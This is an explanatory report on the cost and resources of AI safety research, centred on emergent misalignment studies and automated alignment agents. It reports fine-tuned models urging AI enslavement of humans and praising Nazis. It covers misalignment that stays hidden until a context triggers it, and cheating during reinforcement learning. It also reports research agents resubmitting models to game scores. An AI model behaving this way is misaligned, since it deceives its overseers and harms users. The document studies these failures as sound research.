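In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on the results, Evans (2025) described eight neutral questions that the team asked the trained models, such as a request for three thoughts about humans and AIs. The fine-tuned GPT-4o sometimes answered that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazis or gave dangerous advice without a warning. It did so in about 20% of answers to the selected questions and 5.9% of answers to a larger set. Ordinary GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

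The control datasets are what make the result interesting:

- With the same requests but secure code, the researchers found no misalignment.
- With insecure code that the user had asked for, for example to teach a class, they found essentially none. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the model's answers in this dataset were identical to the originals.
- A comparison model trained to accept harmful requests behaved differently. The insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests, yet gave malicious answers to innocent questions more often.

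The second control is the most informative because it changes only the user's reason for asking. If flawed code alone had caused the problem, this model should have become malicious too. Evans tentatively suggests that a malicious assistant is more likely than a helpful one to secretly give a beginner dangerous code, so each example makes the assistant slightly more malicious. A model could learn to be malicious only when writing code, but nothing in the data rewards it for behaving well elsewhere.

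Quanta Magazine reports that the effect was weaker in GPT-3.5 Turbo and absent in GPT-4o mini unless the researchers asked for answers as code. Evans later found it stronger in GPT-4.1. It also appeared in open-weight models and in base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants. Training on number sequences with bad associations, such as 666, had a similar effect when the test questions resembled the training format.

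### What the GPT-4o experiment cost

If the examples averaged 400 tokens, the dataset came to 2.4 million tokens and one training run cost about $60. The 400-token figure is an estimate, and the true average could easily be half that. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) gives the original settings as a single pass through the data, so the $60 does not need to be multiplied for repeated passes.

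Results vary from run to run, so one run of each model would not have been convincing. Six runs on each of the three code datasets would have cost about $1,080, roughly one credit award. Experiments with other models, the number sequences and ideas that didn't work would have added to that, but the total would probably still have been less than two months of a researcher's salary.

Salaries were again the larger cost. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,171,120 to start a research group led by Evans. It updated that amount in February 2025, the month the paper came out. Good Ventures lists what appears to be the same grant at $1,652,076, updated in July 2025, and names the group as Truthful AI. Neither listing shows how much went towards this paper.

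Truthful AI is a borderline case because its staff work outside the frontier laboratories but have salaries and a large institutional grant. Some of the other authors were not on its payroll. By the time of a 2026 follow-up, Anna Sztyber-Betley was at the Warsaw University of Technology, and Daniel Tan was at University College London and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit. The experiment was cheap enough for someone working alone, but it came from an established group where several people could notice odd results and follow them up.

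### Smaller models with open weights

Biologists study "model organisms", such as fruit flies, because they are easy to keep and breed. Turner, Soligo and colleagues borrowed the idea in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They wanted smaller models that showed the same misalignment more clearly and whose internals anyone could inspect.

They replaced the code with three sets of ordinary text: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up extreme sports. Quanta Magazine reports that 40% of answers were malicious, compared with 5.9% in the original study, and that the answers were more coherent. The teams used different models and perhaps different questions, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. The effect appeared in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families, according to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026).

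The smallest model had 0.5 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion for the Qwen model that had shown the effect best among open-weight models in the original study. At 16 bits per parameter, it takes 1 GB of memory, so a free notebook can run it easily.

The estimates below compare single training runs. For the open-weight models, they use the earlier rule of six operations per parameter per token and assume that an H100 runs at a tenth of its top speed.

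| Training run | Tokens | Price or GPU time | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest GPT-3 on invented celebrities | 1.1 million | $30 per million | $32 |
| GPT-4o on insecure code | 2.4 million | $25 per million | $60 |
| 32-billion-parameter Qwen with LoRA, same number of tokens | 2.4 million | 77 minutes at $3.99 an hour | $5 |
| 0.5-billion-parameter model, same number of tokens | 2.4 million | Just over a minute | Under $0.10 |

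These figures leave out setup, failed runs and analysis, which can matter a lot. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget*, a post with two Harvard College contact addresses, is an example. The researchers trained LoRA adapters on one layer of the 32-billion-parameter model at a time, trying four of its 64 layers at two ranks each. Layers 21 and 41 produced strong misalignment, layer 31 produced a moderate amount and layer 51 almost none. The eight training runs would have cost about $40 on the estimate above, but the researchers said that cost and limited resources stopped them from testing more layers, and they asked readers for spare computing power. An average BlueDot rapid grant of $650 would probably have paid for many more runs.

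#### What researchers could inspect

Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest kind. This adapter shifts a layer's output along one fixed line, and the input affects only the size and sign of the shift. That makes the cause of the change much easier to find than in a model with billions of altered weights.

The same group then found that models trained separately on different data had developed nearly the same direction in their activations. Because a direction found in an already misaligned model might be only a symptom of the misalignment, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) took a pattern from the model before any harmful training and tested it by changing the model directly, with random patterns for comparison. The results support the idea that harmful fine-tuning draws on something the model had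 already learned.

Open weights also allow a more exact test than sampling answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured how much fine-tuning changed a model's preference for a fixed bad answer over a fixed good one. It tested three models, one trained on medical advice, one on financial advice and one on sports advice. In each model, the preference for the bad answer rose in at least 49 of 50 pairs. When the models wrote their own answers, only 27% to 35% were misaligned. However, the researchers had chosen the 50 pairs from the medical model's output, which supplied the bad answers. On ten separate validation pairs, nine shifted towards the bad answer in each model.

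One small set of models has yielded a lot of research, and the people who built them had good support. Quanta attributes the work to Imperial College London, but two of the five authors, Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, worked at Google DeepMind. They could offer advice that a student with a free notebook would struggle to find.

### The laboratories' follow-up

Four months after the original study, OpenAI published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice in eight areas, including law, car maintenance and mathematics. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

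They also trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations, which no customer could access, and compared its 2.1 million features before and after the harmful fine-tuning. The most influential feature was one they called the "toxic persona". Increasing it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it in the misaligned models made bad answers less common. It also distinguished misaligned models from normal ones, sometimes before a test of their answers showed a problem.

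Wang and colleagues also repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which OpenAI doesn't sell. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so safety training neither caused the effect nor prevented it. Fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code. At Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported a related effect when models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning of the kind the company itself uses.

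A small outside group gave the laboratories a problem worth studying, and the laboratories had access to the models needed to study it further. Outsiders could also check part of OpenAI's explanation by looking for similar directions in open-weight models.

### Replications and limits

Costa and Vicente, who are university researchers, repeated the code experiment on two OpenAI models and two large Qwen models. GPT-4o scored each answer's alignment from 0 to 100:

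| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on insecure code lowered the alignment score in every case, but the Qwen results are harder to interpret. Qwen3's coherence fell from 98.8 to 45.6 after training on secure code, so the fine-tuning itself had damaged its answers. After Qwen3.5 was trained on insecure code, only 140 of its 240 answers received a valid alignment score. Without the secure-code control, a reader could mistake some of this damage for misalignment.

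In the largest replication, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the GPT-4o result and tested 12 open-weight models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, collecting over a million answers. They found the effect "far from universal", with only 2 of the 12 models meeting their standard for it. They attributed much of the effect to training for too long.

*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* investigated why studies disagree about whether mixing harmless examples into the training data prevents emergent misalignment. Much of the disagreement came from the test, because longer questions substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that this rate also depends on the judge and the cut-off score, and that two models with similar rates can misbehave in different ways. It measures eight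 behaviours separately and compares each model with a harmless control.

In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but the effect came largely from a difference in length between the good and bad answers. With matched lengths, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. OpenAI's 200-example cure used different models and data, so this result doesn't refute it, but it is a reason to repeat OpenAI's test with matched lengths.

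Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Conditional misalignment* that three proposed remedies reduce or remove the effect on existing tests, but found that the remedies can leave it hidden until something in the context triggers it. A good test score therefore does not prove that a remedy has worked. Evans had already reported that models misbehave more when a question resembles their training examples.

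At least three other groups have reproduced the original result in GPT-4o. The broader claim that narrow harmful training makes language models malicious in general now needs qualifying, because the effect depends on the model, the data and the length of training. Any single percentage given for the effect also depends on the questions asked.

### Which resource mattered most

Credits were probably the easiest resource to replace in both OpenAI-based studies. Either team could have paid for the main experiments with a small cash grant, and Truthful AI's grant was hundreds of times larger than the likely bill.

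The fine-tuning endpoint was more important for emergent misalignment than for the Reversal Curse. Berglund and colleagues also found the Reversal Curse in Llama, and Allen-Zhu and Li found it in models they had trained themselves. Betley's team found emergent misalignment most clearly in GPT-4o, which they could not have trained without the endpoint, however large their grant. If they had been limited to a small or unsuitable open-weight model, they might have seen a few odd answers and moved on.

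Salaried time was essential to both, because in each case researchers noticed something strange while working on another question and were free to change direction. A six-month grant tied to a fixed plan might have paid for the tokens but prevented the discovery. For the open-weight follow-up, downloadable models and experienced mentors were probably the hardest to replace.

### Repeating the studies today

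Nobody can repeat the original Reversal Curse experiment exactly, because OpenAI has shut down the GPT-3 models and every version customers had fine-tuned. The shutdown came on January 4, 2024, less than four months after the paper appeared, and OpenAI stopped new fine-tuning of the replacement models that October. Researchers can still use the public code and data with Llama, and *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) built on the same invented celebrities.

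Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o will soon be hard to reproduce too, because OpenAI is ending new fine-tuning even for active customers in January 2027. Outsiders who already have a misaligned GPT-4o can keep questioning it until OpenAI retires the base model, but they won't be able to use the service to train a new one on different data.

The open-weight versions will remain usable, and researchers no longer need to own or rent GPUs to work with large open-weight models. Costa and Vicente fine-tuned both Qwen models through Tinker, a paid service that handles the hardware. This restores much of the convenience of OpenAI's endpoint, but not the ability to test OpenAI's models.

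*Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* and several other open-weight studies still used GPT-4o to grade answers. The paper notes that GPT-4o favoured round numbers, which a replacement judge may not do. Anyone planning to compare new results with the older ones would do well to regrade a sample of the published answers with both judges while GPT-4o is still available.

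## How rising frontier costs change a small budget

Most of the results described so far came from small models or short prompts and cost little. The newest commercial models can work on their own for hours, and testing how they behave while doing so costs much more. A fixed level of ability has become cheaper over time, but testing whichever model is currently best has become more expensive.

### How fast costs fall and rise

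Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured both trends. They took Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. They multiplied these by the lowest prices on archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, from April 2024 to November 2025. They kept the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, and fitted this equation:

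log(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × log(score / (1 − score)) + c × time

The b term accounts for the higher cost of better scores. A rise from 98% to 99% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 67%, because the last few points are usually the hardest. The c term gives the yearly change in cost for the same score.

| Benchmark | Cost at a given score falls each year by a factor of | 90% interval |
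|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, hard science questions | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software bugs | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 |

A factor below 1 would mean that costs rose, so the data on software bugs are compatible with no fall in costs. That estimate uses only 13 data points, which matters because fixing bugs is the closest of the three to agentic work.

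Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best-scoring model at each date rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the benchmark. The range is rough because their samples include only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. This cost can rise even as prices fall, because better scores have taken many more tokens. If the price per token falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many tokens, the best score costs ten times as much as before.

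Costs also fell unevenly. On GPQA-Diamond, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest range. The cost of an ability that only the best models have today is therefore likely to fall fastest.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate how the price per token changed for equally capable models. From January 2025 to July 2026 it fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), whereas a five- to tenfold fall is 80% to 90%. Other ways of handling errors in the scale and possibly contaminated benchmarks give central estimates from 29% to 59%.

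The two studies cover different periods. Gundlach and colleagues followed the best-value models and counted all the tokens needed for a task, while Zhu's index covers the whole market and includes only the price per token. A researcher who can choose the cheapest adequate model has more reason to use the faster figure.

In the original version, from August 2026, Zhu also reported a result for the cost of a completed task, but withdrew it in the November revision. Artificial Analysis had measured the models' token use only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had applied those counts to earlier months. The revised estimates don't show whether that cost rose or fell. Zhu also cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, but Zhu's data cover too few of the same models to test it.

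For someone on a six-month grant, when prices fall may matter more than how fast they fall on average. Half of the total fall in Zhu's index came in two months of 2025, when new models arrived, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. The prices of existing models barely moved. A budget that depends on a price cut halfway through the project would be unwise.

Prices dropped again in the autumn. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 in November at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). That was 20% below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Forlini's *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (2026) describes an industry price war. OpenAI matched the new price eight days later with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TecAdmin's *November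 2026 AI Models* (2026). Among small models, Claude Haiku 5.5 costs around 75% less to run than Haiku 4.5, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026).

Some low prices are temporary. TecAdmin lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at $2 and $10 until November 30, after which both prices double. A lower price per token may not cut the bill if the model uses more tokens. Fable 5.2, for example, uses tokens to reason before every answer, and users can't turn this off.

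### What an agentic run costs

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agentic coding tasks used about 1,200 times as many tokens as coding chats. Most of these are input tokens. Suppose a run takes 40 steps and the record that the model rereads at each step grows steadily to 100,000 tokens. The average record is 50,000 tokens long, so the model reads about 2 million tokens in total. If it also writes 50,000 tokens, the run costs this much on Claude Opus 5.5:

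2,000,000 × $4 per million + 50,000 × $20 per million = $8 + $1 = $9

A $1,000 credit award buys 111 of these runs. Testing five similarly priced models 1,000 times each under each of three conditions would take 15,000 runs and cost $135,000. That is 3.6 times the example project's whole budget, which includes six months of the researcher's pay.

Caching cuts the bill a lot. The company saves its processed version of text the model has already read, and charges less to use it again. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store new text for five minutes, and on Opus 5.5 only 5% of the normal price to reread it. In the example, 100,000 of the input tokens are new and the other 1.9 million are rereads:

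1,900,000 × $0.20 per million + 100,000 × $5 per million + 50,000 × $20 per million = $0.38 + $0.50 + $1.00 = $1.88

| | Opus 5.5, no caching | Opus 5.5, caching | Fable 5.2, no caching | Fable 5.2, caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | $9.00 | $1.88 | $18.00 | $3.38 |
| Runs for $1,000 | 111 | 531 | 55 | 295 |
| 15,000 runs | $135,000 | $28,200 | $270,000 | $50,700 |

These proportions are realistic. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured coding runs at the list prices of Kimi K3, another recent model. Cached input made up 90% to 94% of the tokens, but output accounted for 50% to 54% of the cost. In the example, output is 53% of the cost with caching and 11% without it. Once caching is on, the best way to save more is usually to have the model write less.

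A researcher who lowers reasoning effort to save money may end up studying a noticeably less capable system, which can change the result. On one of the study's tasks, when the model received the original bug report, it solved the problem 47% of the time at low effort and 99% of the time at high effort.

If a step takes longer than five minutes, as a training job easily can, the cached text expires and the model has to process the whole record again. For a 100,000-token record, that costs 50 cents instead of 2 cents. Anthropic also offers one-hour storage at twice the input price, which would add about 30 cents to the example run. Changing something near the beginning of the record has the same effect as expiry, because the cached version no longer matches the text after the change.

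Caching lets some experiments avoid repeating most of the run. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a model cheats once it has discovered that a test is broken. They can save the record at that point and request 100 continuations. With 500-token replies, these cost about $3.50, compared with $188 for 100 complete cached runs. The result applies only to that history, so the researcher would want to repeat the test from several others.

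Smaller samples also save money. With 100 runs in each of the 15 combinations, the cached cost falls to $2,820. That many runs is enough to distinguish a cheating rate of 10% from one of 25%, but not from one of 12%. Actual bills can differ a lot from these averages. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found large differences between runs, especially on expensive problems, so a small pilot and a spending limit for each run are sensible precautions.

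Long research tasks cost far more than $9. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol a $3,000 API budget and six days to investigate one research question. The agent spent it all in just over two days. That one attempt cost three times Anthropic's usual credit award, not counting GPUs.

Waiting could bring the cost down. If the price of a given level of ability fell fivefold in a year, the $28,200 experiment would cost $5,640 a year later. With Zhu's 40% fall, it would cost about $16,900. Waiting works for questions about what models of a certain ability do, but badly for questions about a particular closed model, which the company may have retired by then.

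### Whether open-weight models are enough

People often suggest that researchers avoid these prices by using open-weight models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the performance of open-weight models trails that of the best models by a few months to a year. In their own data, most of the best-value models at low and medium cost were open, while closed models had the highest scores.

Studying the internals of a very large model takes many GPUs. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, it takes about 1,000 GB of memory, so a researcher would need at least 13 GPUs with 80 GB each, and in practice 16, because providers usually rent them in machines of eight. At $3.99 per GPU-hour, 16 GPUs cost about $64 an hour, or $2,550 for a 40-hour week. The example project's 300 GPU-hours would last less than 19 hours.

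Rounded to 4 bits per weight, the model would fit on one eight-GPU machine for about $32 an hour, but the rounding might change the behaviour being studied. Full training with the standard recipe would need about 16,000 GB of GPU memory, or 200 GPUs, at roughly $800 an hour. GPU rents rose in 2026, making both options harder to afford.

Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token. This saves computation but not much memory, because the model may need any of its parameters for the next token. Gundlach and colleagues found that models of this kind were increasingly the best value among open models at higher scores. The open models closest to the frontier therefore tend to need the most hardware.

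Researchers who only need text from a large open model can buy tokens from a company that hosts it, so they don't have to rent the hardware. The tokens are often cheap.

Open-weight models are a good substitute for frontier models when the question is about a method or a general mechanism. If a way of detecting deception fails on every open model, there is little reason to spend $50,000 testing it on Fable 5.2. But open models are poorly suited to questions about one company's training. Emergent misalignment, for example, was clear in GPT-4o but not in most of the open-weight models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested.

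### AI agents as research labour

In the example budget, 96% of the money pays for a person's time. If an AI agent can do some of that person's work, part of the money moves from salary to tokens and GPUs. Two studies from Anthropic suggest that agents can already do some of this work on problems with a clear score.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This is a small version of a real alignment problem, since people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two human researchers spent seven days on it and recovered 23% of the performance lost by relying on the weak teacher. The agents then worked for five days, a total of 800 agent-hours, and recovered 97%. Anthropic's summary, *automated alignment researchers*, puts the cost at about $18,000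 for tokens and training, or $22 per agent-hour. The two models had about 4 billion and half a billion parameters, small enough for one rented GPU.

#### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried a wider range of problems, choosing ten failures that included deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each one, they picked an open-weight model of 2 to 7 billion parameters that showed the failure and had five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to fix it by training the model.

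The agents read earlier research, proposed a method, wrote a short paper about it and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU. They then saw their score, and the other agents' results, before trying again. They could continue for up to 48 hours. The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement they had achieved:

share achieved = (score − original score) / (best possible score − original score)

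The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of three to five of these shares. This mean is zero if any share is zero, so a method had to improve results on every test. A monitoring program blocked methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

On all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size. Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

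The comparison favours the agents because they, unlike the people, could revise their methods after seeing the score. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead is probably luck, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten models, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points, which may have been a side effect. The check for lost abilities would usually miss a drop smaller than about 11 points. The monitor detected cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

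Chen and colleagues give the cost of an agent as about $4 an hour for API use, excluding GPUs, compared with the $150 an hour they paid people. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960 at that rate. If 150 attempts each took half an hour of training and up to half an hour of testing, they would use up to 150 GPU-hours, or about $600 at the earlier H100 price (an H200 usually costs more). The total would be roughly $1,560 per failure, which a small grant could cover.

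#### Two rejected papers

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a more open-ended task. They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers and asked an agent to write a paper on it good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when tabular data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

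The agents ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for API use and separate GPU credits. They did all the engineering without help, including hundreds of GPU-hours of experiments. Their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with sensible ideas, dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets, and never started over. When an AI reviewer told them the research was flawed, they added caveats. Both used less than half their API money. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent, which repeated the second project, made many of the same mistakes and spent all of its API money.

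The work had some value. One agent found that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers didn't produce broad misalignment, a result the paper's reviewers thought was potentially interesting. Two projects are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew an AI had written the papers, and some members of the team were already sceptical about AI automating its own development. This may have biased the scores, but they were low enough that bias is unlikely to explain them entirely.

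#### What this does to a budget

| Worker | Cost per hour | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher in the example budget | $37.50 | $6,000 a month for 160 hours |
| Person hired by Chen and colleagues | $150 | Pay for developing an idea |
| Agent in Chen and colleagues | About $4 | API use |
| Agent in Wen and colleagues | $22 | Tokens and training |
| Opus 4.8 agent in Kirgis and colleagues | About $7 to $9 | API use |
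| GPT-5.6 Sol agent in Kirgis and colleagues | About $60 | API use |

An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a person's, but the table shows that comparing $4 with $150 overstates the agents' cost advantage for independent work. Many independent researchers earn far less than $150 an hour, and the agents' full cost can be several times $4.

Suppose a researcher spends two months designing tests and checking results, and uses agents on three failures at $1,560 each. Pay comes to $12,000 and tokens and GPUs to $4,680, so computing is 28% of the budget instead of 4%. Funders who pay only stipends would be a poor fit for this kind of project.

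Checking the agents' work could become the largest cost. Spending 20 minutes reading each of 150 methods takes 50 hours, worth $1,875 at the example salary, which is more than the agents cost to run. A reliable test has already ranked these methods, so a researcher can save time by checking only the best few, but much alignment research has no such test. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that on tasks that are hard to supervise, agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

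The title of Chen and colleagues' paper limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, while Anthropic's post on the same study is called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's narrower title better describes what a small project can delegate today, because someone still has to decide which failure matters and build a test that measures it. This work suits independent researchers fairly well, since it takes judgement and patience more than hardware.

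### The dispute over being priced out

One group spent $5,000 testing how GPT-4 handled long texts, and a single run of SWE-bench Verified costs thousands of dollars on some models. Gundlach and colleagues write that the cost of long and agentic tests makes "independent and academic benchmarking prohibitive", and that private companies such as Artificial Analysis have taken over much of the work. These companies share some results but keep other data to themselves. Gundlach and colleagues expect that if costs keep rising, the best models will be available mainly to people with large budgets.

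Their own data are less discouraging. The average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly constant, and older abilities became much cheaper. Their argument is strongest for someone who wants to compare many of the newest models on several long tests, and it barely applies to a researcher who asks one model short questions.

The case for working on questions that are cheap to study has support from people with very different interests. OpenAI has said that the labs have no special advantage in conceptual and exploratory work, and BlueDot Impact funds small experiments. Chen and colleagues' experiments also support the case, though that wasn't their purpose, because methods developed in half an hour on a 2-billion-parameter model often worked on larger ones.

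The case for cheap outside research has limits. A laboratory that praises such research has an interest in outsiders studying something other than its newest product. Some behaviour may also appear only when a capable model works for hours with tools, and short questions would not reveal it.

| Research | How costs are changing | Main obstacle for an independent researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and concepts | Little change | Pay |
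| Internals of small open models | Low already | Time, skill and mentoring |
| Short questions to closed models | Falling for a given ability | Model retirement and account rules |
| Training fixes for known failures in small models | Falling as agents improve | A reliable test |
| Agentic behaviour of the newest models | Rising for the best model | Tokens |
| Internals of trillion-parameter models | High | Hardware and engineering |
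| Models with restricted release | Price makes little difference | Permission |

Both sides are mostly right, but about different kinds of research. An independent researcher can still do several important kinds of work, but is less able to check a company's claims about how its newest model behaves over a long task. If outsiders can't afford to check those claims, the public has to rely on the companies, governments and a few well-funded organisations.

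Independent researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by sharing costs. If one group publishes the complete records of 1,000 agentic runs, others can study them without paying to repeat the runs. Gundlach and colleagues also ask researchers to publish token counts and prices with their results. This takes almost no effort and would help future applicants write realistic budgets.

### Models that money cannot buy

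Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same token price as Fable 5.2. According to TecAdmin, it is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic sells it only to organisations that pass a verification programme and to some business customers. A researcher who doesn't qualify could study Fable 5.2 instead, but would find it hard to tell whether a refusal came from the model's training or from the added safeguards.

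Other models are never released. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on their alignment test, compared with 72% for the released model. This is probably the study's most relevant result for future systems, but outsiders could not repeat it on any budget because they have no access to the early version.

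A company can also release a model widely but limit what it does. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest model, on their research tasks, but Anthropic had restricted its abilities in frontier AI research. The company may have good safety reasons for this, but much alignment research involves training and testing models, so the limits could make the best agents less useful for it. Outsiders also can't easily measure what the unrestricted version can do. The team, which includes researchers at Princeton, Stanford and UK AISI, was still trying to get access in August 2026.
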